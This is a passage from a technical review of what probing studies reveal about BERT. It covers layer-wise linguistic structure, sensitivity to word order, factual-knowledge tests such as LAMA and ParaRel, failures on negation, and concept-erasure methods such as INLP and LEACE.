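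By both measures, part-of-speech tags came earliest in BERT-large's layers, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across more of them.

Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe for names first labelled Toronto a place. It switched to an organisation, meaning the team, after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". A later stage of the supposed pipeline seems to have influenced an earlier one.

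### Problems with the pipeline claim

An average layer can suggest that information is concentrated in one part of the network when it is spread throughout. BERT-large has 25 layers including the input, numbered 0 to 24. If a probe used them all equally, its average layer, or centre of gravity, would be 12, the middle of the network. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for two tasks about meaning, so the averages for those tasks are little help in locating the information within BERT.

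The two measures also differ for many tasks, with scores improving most in layers 1 to 7 while the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple shortcuts solve many examples in the early layers. For instance, about 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0. A task may therefore have an early expected layer because many of its examples are easy, even if BERT doesn't complete the task until later layers.

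Other studies found different orders. Rogers and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2019) got their best results for both part-of-speech tags and short phrases from the middle layers rather than the early ones. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. A probe might get most tags right at layer 3 and a few more at layer 7. A team measuring improvements would then place the task early, while a team looking for the best layer would place it late.

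Jawahar and colleagues proposed a simpler division in 2019, with surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Rogers and colleagues found the placement of meaning surprising, because only one of the tasks that tested it had its best score at the final layer. Scores on three others peaked around the middle layers and then dropped considerably.

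In 2022, Niu and colleagues re-examined the pipeline and this three-part division and found no conclusive support for either. They used a new probe that also considered a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the probe's random starting point. They found stronger regularities than those across layers, so they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

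The choice of linguistic labels can also change which layers look important, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych found for semantic roles. This makes it hard to defend any fixed order of tasks across layers.

The evidence for the middle layers is stronger. In the 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues, 56 studies reported where a probe was best at detecting syntax, and the middle layers were the most common answer. Hewitt and Manning also got their best results a little past the halfway point, in layer 7 of 12 and layers 15 and 16 of 24. But the reviewed studies usually describe syntax as weaker in the other layers, not absent. Graichen and colleagues prefer to describe a gradual change across overlapping layers, from surface cues to more abstract structure.

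### Does BERT need word order?

Sinha and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021. They pre-trained BERT-style models on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks. The models still did well on many tasks, including some designed to be hard without word order, and surprisingly well on some probes for syntax. English grammar depends heavily on word order, so the models should have done much worse if they needed grammar. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training succeeds largely because models learn which words occur together.

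Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the shuffled text still contained information about order. One reason was that the earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them. For example, "the penguin is flightless" might become "is flightless penguin the", which the tokenizer splits into "is", "flight", "##less", "penguin", "the". The two pieces of "flightless" stay together and in order. From many such words, a model can learn that nearby positions are related.

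Shuffling text after the tokenizer has split words into pieces removes the clue given by the order of pieces within a word. Abdou and colleagues found that models trained on such text still retained a little information about order, because some words are more common in short sentences and others in long ones. They also found other language tasks that require knowledge of word order, often more than a model could learn during fine-tuning.

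The reply weakens the claim that word order hardly matters. But if a model trained on shuffled sentences does well on a general task benchmark such as GLUE, a high score on that benchmark still does not show that BERT uses syntax. The same applies to any syntactic probe that such a model passes.

Subject-verb agreement tests are better evidence of grammatical knowledge. "The penguin near the boats" and "the penguins near the boat" each contain one singular and one plural noun, so a model needs word order to know which noun the verb should agree with. In ordinary sentences it might guess the subject from the meaning, but that would not help with the sentences in which Goldberg tested BERT on random content words of the same part of speech as the originals.

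### Do models represent grammaticality itself?

Minimal pairs test whether a model assigns a higher probability to one sentence than to another, but probability is not the same as grammaticality. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical but contains a common mistake, and a grammatical sentence can be long, odd and very unlikely. A model could get many minimal pairs right without separately representing whether a sentence is grammatical.

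Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a representation of grammaticality in six autoregressive base models. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on each model's vector for the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

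Real grammatical errors are rarely this crude, but the probe also worked on three English benchmarks it had not seen in training. It separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the models' probabilities did, and performed best on the middle layers. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, the probabilities identified the plausible one better than the probe did. This suggests the probe was measuring something other than how likely a sentence is.

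The scores still correlate with probability, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues could also predict a sentence's probability fairly well from the same vectors, and adding the probability to the probe's input did not consistently help. The vectors therefore seem to contain information about both grammaticality and probability, which a linear probe can partly separate.

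Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for something more specific: features inside a model that become active when a sentence breaks a rule. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They selected the features that were more active on BLiMP's unacceptable sentences and switched them off. If these features really detected errors, switching them off should have had three effects:

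1. The unacceptable sentences become more probable.
2. The acceptable sentences barely change.
3. The unacceptable sentences gain more than the acceptable ones.

The first effect was common, but the other two were often absent. In GPT-2, for example, switching off the candidate features for subject–verb agreement raised the log-probability of unacceptable sentences by 0.26 and of acceptable ones by 0.23, so these features seem to affect sentences in general rather than errors in particular. All three effects appeared together with statistical significance in only one of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 grammatical phenomena.

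These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A linear probe can combine weak signals from thousands of entries in a vector, so it can detect grammaticality even if no single feature does. Wang and colleagues also found that probes on small random sets of neurons still worked to some extent, which suggests that the signal is spread across many neurons. Hardy and Padó also note that their own method may have missed relevant features, or that the autoencoders may have merged them with other features. Neither study tested BERT, so we don't know from them whether its vectors contain a similar signal.

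## What does BERT know about word meaning and facts?

BERT's vectors tend to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, and the model can complete many sentences about the world correctly. But some of its right answers may come from shortcuts rather than knowledge, such as guessing from how a name sounds or giving the most common answer to that kind of question. Much of the research on BERT's factual knowledge has examined how often this happens.

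### Word senses, numbers and names

If BERT distinguishes the meanings of "bank", its vectors for the word should form separate clusters for money and rivers. Rogers and colleagues cite two studies that found such clusters, Wiedemann and colleagues (2019) and Schmidt and Hofmann (2020). The clusters help BERT with word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. But the vectors reflect more than meaning. Mickus and colleagues (2019) found that a word's vector also depends on the position of its sentence, probably because next-sentence prediction trains BERT to keep the two texts in its input apart.

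BERT is worse at representing numbers. Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this with tasks that involved adding numbers or recovering their values from BERT's vectors. BERT did not represent decimals well, and its performance did not carry over to numbers outside the training data. The tokenizer is part of the problem, because it can split numbers of similar value into very different pieces.

BERT also handles names poorly. In "Maria thanked Alice because she had helped", "she" should refer to Alice, and changing Alice's name to Sofia should not change who "she" is. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found that replacing names in a coreference task changed 85% of BERT's predictions. Yet probes can identify names in BERT's vectors very accurately. These results are compatible because BERT can encode that "Alice" and "Sofia" are both names and still treat them differently if they appear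 in different contexts in its training text.

### Roles and context

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT on sentences from experiments with human readers. One set of 88 sentences tests semantic roles. For example, "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" should end in "served", but "which waitress the customer had ___" should not. BERT-large gave the expected verb a higher probability when the nouns were in the right order than when they were reversed for 86.4% of items. The difference in probability was more than 0.01 for only 43.2% of items, although the share of people choosing the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two orders.

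BERT's predictions therefore depend on word order, but it often fails to predict a better verb for the reversed sentence. In the restaurant example, its top prediction was "served" for both orders. Across the set, the word people chose most often was among BERT-large's top five predictions in 37.5% of cases.

Rogers and colleagues illustrate BERT's knowledge of roles with the verb "tip". BERT prefers "to tip a waiter" to "to tip a chef", and "to tip a chef" to "to tip a robin", so even its wrong choices seem to reflect meaning. In one of Ettinger's test items, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing "that ___". BERT-large gave the right word (here "lipstick") a higher probability than both wrong ones ("mascara" and "bracelet") in 79.4% of 34 such contexts. These results directly support only part of the claim about BERT's choices, because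 Ettinger's scores do not compare the two wrong words with each other.

Shuffling words changed BERT's predictions in Ettinger's tests, though Rogers and colleagues also cite Ettinger for the claim that it did not. BERT-large's first choice was right in 35.3% of the 34 contexts, but in only 17.4% after Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence. Many of the contexts that BERT still got right contained a word that gave the answer away, such as "touchdown" for "football".

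Items without such a word were harder. In one, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow his neighbour's ___. BERT-large suggested "car", "house" and "room", which a neighbour might own but which would not cut lumber.

### The LAMA test

The best-known test of BERT's factual knowledge is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. It works as follows:

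1. Take a fact from a database in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence).
2. Write one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]".
3. Fill in the subject and hide the object: "Dante was born in ___".
4. Have the model rank about 21,000 candidate words, which are the words that all the tested models have in their vocabularies. If the database lists other correct answers, remove them first.
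5. Score the question 1 if the correct word comes first and 0 if it does not.

The overall score is precision at rank one, averaged first within each relation and then across relations:

P@1 = (1/|R|) Σᵣ (1/|Fᵣ|) Σ_f [rank(f) = 1]

R is the set of relations, and Fᵣ is the set of facts for relation r. The bracket equals 1 if the model ranks the correct object of fact f first, and 0 otherwise.

LAMA's scoring is strict. BERT-large scored 0 on the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti because it ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the correct answer. It also scored 0 for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" instead of "dog", and "Birds have ___" with "wings" instead of "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects that a blank often has several correct answers, which LAMA's ranking tends to ignore.

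### Results by type of fact

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with two main baselines. One always gives the most common answer for the relation in the test data. The other is a program that extracts facts from text. They gave the program Wikipedia sentences that state the tested facts and helped it match names to the right people and places.

These are the percentages correct. The first three rows use facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia.

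| Type of fact | Relations | Most common answer | Extraction program | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as a country's capital | 2 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one, such as the channel that first showed a series | 23 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many, such as countries that share a border | 16 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| Place of birth | 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
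| Place of death | 1 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| Common sense, such as what birds can do | 16 | 4.8 | not tested | 19.2 |

Across all the Wikidata facts, BERT-large scored 32.3% and the extraction program 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT was competitive with a database built automatically from text. That conclusion depends heavily on the two one-to-one relations, without which BERT would average about 30% and the program about 35%. On many-to-many relations, BERT is only slightly better than always giving the most common answer.

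When BERT's first answer was wrong, the right one was often ranked close behind. On the Wikidata facts, the right word was among its top ten about 60% of the time. On 305 questions adapted from SQuAD, BERT scored 17.4%, compared with 37.5% for a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia. The gap was much smaller when a right answer anywhere in the top ten counted (57.1% against 63.5%).

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be right for the wrong reasons, such as having learned which words tend to appear together. They also found that BERT did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. Recalling a fact should depend on how often the text mentions its subject, so this pattern is what one would expect if BERT often guesses common answers.

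### Guesses from names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT-base on the native languages of several French-speaking actors. The model answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The answer for Marais is correct, but BERT may have guessed it from his name.

To estimate how much such guesses contribute to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues removed two kinds of question. In the first, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". In the second, a person's name suggests the answer. To find these, they had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and dropped the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions.

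BERT-base scored 29.2% on the full set of questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a vector for the person or thing in place of the name. Its score barely changed, from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the removed questions seem to have been easier only for a model that could use the name.

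BERT may not have guessed every answer the filters removed. Its training text may well include the fact that Jean Marais was French, and the test cannot show whether BERT had stored it. The filtered score is a more cautious estimate of BERT's knowledge, and it is still about 70 to 75% of the original.

### Guesses at the typical answer

A model can also do well by guessing the most common answer. If 40% of the people in a test were born in London, answering "London" every time scores 40%. With 20 equally common birthplaces, the same strategy scores 5%.

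Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, used this idea to test BERT-large. They built a second set of questions, Wiki-Uni, which covers the same 41 Wikidata relations as LAMA, but each correct answer to a relation appears equally often. BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on Wiki-Uni. The five words it gave most often for a relation made up 58% of its answers on LAMA and 52% on Wiki-Uni, even though the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the Wiki-Uni questions.

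They then hid the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___", leaving BERT with only the template. For more than half of the relations, its predictions with and without the subject correlated above 0.6. They describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the template suggests a range of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

Cao and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are not reliable sources of facts. This seems right, but their figures suggest that BERT has some factual knowledge. Always giving the most common answer would score about 22% on LAMA and 1.7% on Wiki-Uni, so BERT beats that strategy by more on Wiki-Uni (about 15 points) than on LAMA (about 8). Some of this advantage may come from names that give the answer away.

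Adding an example to the question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", improved BERT's scores mainly by helping it choose the right type of answer. It did not help BERT choose among answers of that type. Adding a passage about the subject helped mainly when the passage contained the answer or let BERT infer it.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) similarly concludes, from a different experiment, that BERT's knowledge is mainly guesswork. Combining BERT with a system that searches Wikipedia raised LAMA scores by about 10 points, even though BERT had been trained on Wikipedia. This shows that BERT failed to recall many facts from its training text, but not that its correct answers were guesses.

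### Do better prompts reveal more knowledge?

Petroni and colleagues tested each relation with one hand-written template. They argued that the resulting scores were a lower bound on BERT's factual knowledge, because BERT might fail to produce a fact with one wording but produce it with another. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of the awkward prompt "Obama is a ___ by profession". BERT might do better with "Obama worked as a ___".

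Jiang and colleagues searched for better templates automatically, partly by collecting phrases that link known subjects and objects in text. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that using a varied set of these prompts raised BERT's LAMA scores significantly. In tests by Cao and colleagues, prompts collected from text scored 39.5%, and the original templates scored 30.4%. A third kind, found by a program that searches for the wording that works best on known facts, scored 40.4%.

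The lower-bound argument holds only if a correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact. Cao and colleagues suspected that the new prompts were only steering BERT towards common answers. They removed the subject from each kind of prompt and compared the distribution of BERT's answers with that of the answers in LAMA. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 12.27 for the original templates, 10.40 for the prompts collected from text, and 10.27 for those found by search. The kinds of prompt that drew more correct answers from BERT also had lower divergences.

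The individual prompts are more convincing evidence than these three averages. When the task was to predict the city where someone worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, while "x used to work in y" scored only 11.0%. The higher-scoring prompt states a different fact, though a person's birthplace may be a good guess for where they worked.

Some improvements seem to come from correcting a bad question. On citizenship, BERT scored 0% with the original template and 43.6% with "x returned to y". The original template produced sentences such as "Harumi Inoue is a ___ citizen", where the expected answer was "Japan". The grammatical answer is "Japanese", so the 0% is weak evidence that BERT didn't know her nationality.

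Results from prompts trained on known facts are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a prompt can learn about the answers from its training examples, which can raise the score even if BERT has not stored the facts. Probes that learn a task by themselves pose the same problem, so trained prompts need similar controls.

### The same fact in different words

If BERT has stored a fact, it should give the same answer however the question is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. They included only templates that experts agreed meant the same thing, such as "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" and "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___". They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have a single correct answer.

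Consistency is the share of template pairs that lead to the same answer, whether or not it is correct. With n templates, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose four templates about *Seinfeld* lead BERT to answer NBC three times and ABC once. Three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%.

To make the task easier, Elazar and colleagues restricted the models to the possible answers for each relation. BERT-large still gave the same answer for only 61.1% of pairs of paraphrased prompts. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%), as one would expect if it had partly learned the first group.

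| Measure | BERT-large (%) | Always the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with LAMA's original template | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Correct with at least one template | 65.7 | 23.2 |
| Correct with every template | 29.5 | 23.1 |

The 65.7% figure probably overstates BERT's knowledge, because each relation has nearly nine templates on average, and one of them may produce the right answer by luck. The 29.5% figure may understate it, because a single unusual wording can cause a failure. Even so, 29.5% is only about six points higher than the score of a strategy that uses no knowledge of the subject.

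Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases. This made the model more consistent, even on relations not used in the training, but not fully consistent. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) introduced ParaRel*, a revised version of Elazar and colleagues' test, to study the effects of model size and of giving models retrieved text.

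### Negation and misleading words

Negation is one of the clearest weaknesses that researchers found in BERT. Ettinger used simple sentences about 18 things, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. BERT always gave the true ending a higher probability in the positive sentences, but never in the negative ones. For example, it gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" in both sentences about the robin.

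BERT did much better on sentences that people might plausibly write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large preferred the true ending in all the natural negative sentences, but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". There were only eight sentences of each kind. Ettinger suspects that BERT succeeded on the natural sentences because similar statements are more common in its training text.

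In the 1983 study that supplied the robin sentences, readers' brain responses within about half a second also showed that "bird" was the more expected ending after "not". People can then work out what the sentence means, but BERT's final prediction showed no evidence that it did. BERT is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true, and people rarely write "A robin is not a tree".

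Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a much larger test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by adding "not" to the questions in LAMA. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Its first choice stayed the same for 45% of many-to-one facts and 54% of many-to-many facts.

Their conclusion that models do not distinguish positive from negative questions is a little too strong, since BERT's first choice often changed when a question was negated. But its full ranking of words usually changed less than it should have. For example, the rankings for "Einstein was born in ___" and "Einstein was not born in ___" would typically be more alike than those for "Einstein was born in ___" and "Newton was born in ___". This held for all but two groups of facts.

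BERT's design does not seem to prevent it from learning negation. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT-base on artificial sentences that followed strict rules, so that if something was good, it was also not bad. The model correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Choosing between true and false is easier than filling in a blank, but the perfect score shows that BERT can learn negation from labelled examples.

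The same study tested whether an irrelevant word could distract BERT. For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", BERT-large correctly predicted Moscow. When the researchers put "Kiev?" before the sentence, it predicted Kiev. They repeated this with questions that BERT had answered correctly, using wrong answers that it had ranked highly. It then got 60% of the many-to-one questions wrong, including nearly all of those about birthplaces. With random words instead, it got 22% of the many-to-one questions wrong. When 20 neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the question, it still got 41% wrong.

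Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT relies more on shallow pattern matching than on recalling facts. Their test is a somewhat unfair measure of a model that predicts text, because real texts often repeat words, and the answer to a question like "Kiev?" may well be Kiev. But the test shows that a single nearby word can make BERT miss a fact it otherwise gets right.

In 2021, Dufter and colleagues suggested that BERT finds words of the right type and then picks the one most similar to the subject. This would explain many of these errors. For example, "fly" is closely associated with "birds" whether or not the sentence contains "not". *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) tested explanations of this kind more directly by estimating how properties of the training data affect a model's predictions.

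### Having facts and reasoning with them

Even if BERT has stored two facts, it may not be able to combine them. Forbes and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the properties of objects and the things people can do with them. In Rogers and colleagues' summary of the result, BERT can predict that houses are big and that people can walk into them, but it cannot infer that houses are bigger than people.

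This may be because people seldom write down something so obvious. Da and Kasai found in 2019 that BERT also did poorly on visual and other perceptual properties, which writers tend to assume their readers know. A model that learns mainly which words appear together would do worst on facts that writers leave out.

Missing text is probably not the whole explanation. Rogers and colleagues cite Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) and Zhou and colleagues (2020), who found that performance fell as questions required more inference steps. A high LAMA score is therefore weak evidence that BERT can use the facts it has learned, because each LAMA question tests a single fact that the training text may state outright.

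### Facts that models hold but do not state

Most objections to LAMA are that it credits BERT with facts the model has not stored. Recent work on large language models has returned to the opposite concern, that a model may store a fact but fail to produce it. Petroni and colleagues raised this concern when they described LAMA's scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

*Inside-Out* (2025) calls this "hidden knowledge" and defines it as the amount by which the knowledge a model encodes in its parameters (internal knowledge) exceeds the knowledge it expresses in its outputs (external knowledge). The paper's definition of knowledge also does not depend on a single answer, whereas LAMA counts a fact as known only if the model ranks the right word first.

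All the models tested had some hidden knowledge, though the amount varied. In extreme cases, a model had a perfect score on the paper's measure of knowledge for a question but was very unlikely to produce the right answer even once in many attempts. This limits the common method of generating many answers and picking the best, because the right answer may never be among them.

This finding makes the lower-bound argument more plausible for large models, but it does not resolve the objections to LAMA. A score based on a model's internal state can also be too high if the method used to read that state contributes to the answer, as a probe can. And an answer that a model almost never gives is of little use to someone asking the question, even if the model has stored the fact.

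## Does BERT use the knowledge that probes find?

A probe can find information that has no effect on BERT's predictions, so researchers use interventions to test whether the model relies on that information. The results suggest that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but they also show that an intervention can easily damage something else in the model and exaggerate the effect.

Here is an invented model that fills a blank with either "is" or "are". Its vector at the blank has two entries. The first is positive if the subject is plural, and the second is positive if the subject is an animal. The model picks "are" when the first entry is positive and "is" when it is negative.

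| Sentence | Vector | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The penguins ___ wet | (1, 3) | are |
| The penguin ___ wet | (−1, 3) | is |
| The boats ___ wet | (1, −3) | are |
| The boat ___ wet | (−1, −3) | is |

A probe that reads the second entry can identify the animals perfectly, but setting that entry to 0 in all four vectors would not change any of the model's choices. A probe for number would be just as accurate, and the model does depend on number.

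### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT-base's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Collect the vectors for a large set of labelled words.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
3. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w, this changes each vector h to h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. The product w·h′ is then 0 for every word, so this classifier has nothing left to go on.
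4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one point better than always giving the most common label.
5. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and compare its accuracy with the original.
6. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors, as a control.

The algorithm has to repeat because the vectors may contain the same property in several directions. Each round removes one direction per label, so removing information about 12 broad parts of speech took 22 rounds and eliminated 264 directions from vectors with 768 entries. Losing that many directions could hurt the model whatever they contained, so the random control is needed for comparison.

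The next table gives the results for BERT's final layer. The words were visible to BERT, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
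| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest result is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the algorithm removed 738 directions and the random control did nearly as much damage.

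Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words masked, so that BERT had to predict them from context. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced its accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3%, while the control reduced it only to 54.6%. The loss was largest for function words. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4% on conjunctions and from 82 to 17% on determiners, but only from 43 to 34% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", as one would expect if it had lost the information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

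The paper is best known for concluding that a probe's accuracy does not predict how important a property is, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (0.085). But this test covered only six properties, and with so few, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of what a probe found. The probe for names scored highest, but always guessing the most common label in that task would be right for 86% of words. When the properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on such a guess, the correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77. Some of this correlation may arise because the algorithm removes more directions for properties with more labels.

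The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find something BERT does not use. The probes did better than always guessing the most common label by about 25 points, yet removing the boundaries from the final layer did not lower BERT's accuracy. In the masked test, however, removing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them at the end.

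The layer where removing information does the most damage can also differ from the layer where a probe performs best. When the words were visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in BERT's supposed pipeline. When the words were masked, removal did the most damage at layers 3 and 12. Most probing studies leave the words visible, but BERT's pre-training hides most of the words it has to predict, so these studies may reveal little about how BERT predicts a masked word.

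### When removal damages other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a drop in performance after INLP does not show that the model used the property. INLP removes whatever its classifier relies on, which may include other information correlated with the property. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because also using a correlated feature can separate the classes by a wider margin.

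The invented model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that most animals in the training text are plural. A classifier for "animal" might then learn the direction (1, 2), which still classifies all four examples correctly but also draws on the entry for number. Removing that direction gives these vectors:

| Sentence | Before | After | Model's new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penguins ___ wet | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) | is |
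| The penguin ___ wet | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | is |
| The boats ___ wet | (1, −3) | (2, −1) | are |
| The boat ___ wet | (−1, −3) | (0.4, −0.2) | are |

The model now gets two of the four verbs wrong, though it never used the information about animals. That information is still there, since the second entry remains positive for both animals. INLP would therefore run another round, which would reduce every vector to (0, 0) because the vectors have only two dimensions.

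Kumar and colleagues report the same problem in experiments on four datasets. The more closely the unwanted property was correlated with the main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the model did no better than chance.

Later methods try to remove less. Mean projection, which two groups proposed in 2022, uses the average vector for each label instead of a trained classifier. In the example, if the four sentences are equally common, the average is (0, 3) for animals and (0, −3) for objects. The averages differ only in the second entry, so removing that difference keeps the information about verbs.

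Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why averages are the right place to look. They prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average vector:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i

where X is the vector and Z is the label. Many edits would achieve this. Their method, LEACE, finds the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance:

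r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions connected with the label, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT-base, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions with LEACE and 360 with INLP. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, which agrees with the original finding for visible words. In the same experiment, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6.

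*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the original tests with all three methods. Each cell below shows BERT's accuracy after the property was removed, followed by its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed. The unmodified model scored 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, 45 types (%) | Part of speech, 12 types (%) |
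|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three tests, which contradicts the original result for the 45 parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in INLP's classifier training, which led it to remove 765 directions instead of 585. The newer methods had to remove only 45 directions, and their results support the claim that BERT uses this information. But the loss is 23 or 29 points, not the 82 that the original INLP result suggested. For the 12 parts of speech, the loss with LEACE is only 4 points.

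These figures come from single runs, although the researchers report similar results from repeated runs. The random control is also easier to beat than it used to be. Removing 45 random directions out of 768 barely affects BERT, so removing almost any 45 directions that carry useful information would do more harm.

To address this, the researchers ran a second control in which they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to about 97% in all three tests after mean projection or LEACE, but reached only 87% for grammatical relations after INLP. This suggests that the labels could replace nearly all of what the newer methods removed. But 97% is higher than the original 94%, so the labels and the retraining must also have added something.

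Erasing one property can still remove information about others correlated with it. If most animals in the example were plural, the average vectors for animals and objects would also differ in number, and methods based on averages would remove some of the information about number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor to LEACE called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the vectors and the labels of the main task.

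All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can read, and BERT's later layers may recover the rest. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to every layer in turn, using autoregressive models. INLP could not do this without reducing the output to gibberish. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, removing parts of speech with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal had no visible effect. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, so the estimate of how much a model uses parts of speech still depends on the removal method.

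### Changing a property instead of removing it

In normal use, a model never processes a sentence without parts of speech, so its behaviour after that information is removed may be hard to interpret. Researchers can instead change a property from one value to another. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks". If BERT uses the subject's number, changing it from singular to plural in BERT's vector should make BERT prefer "lock".

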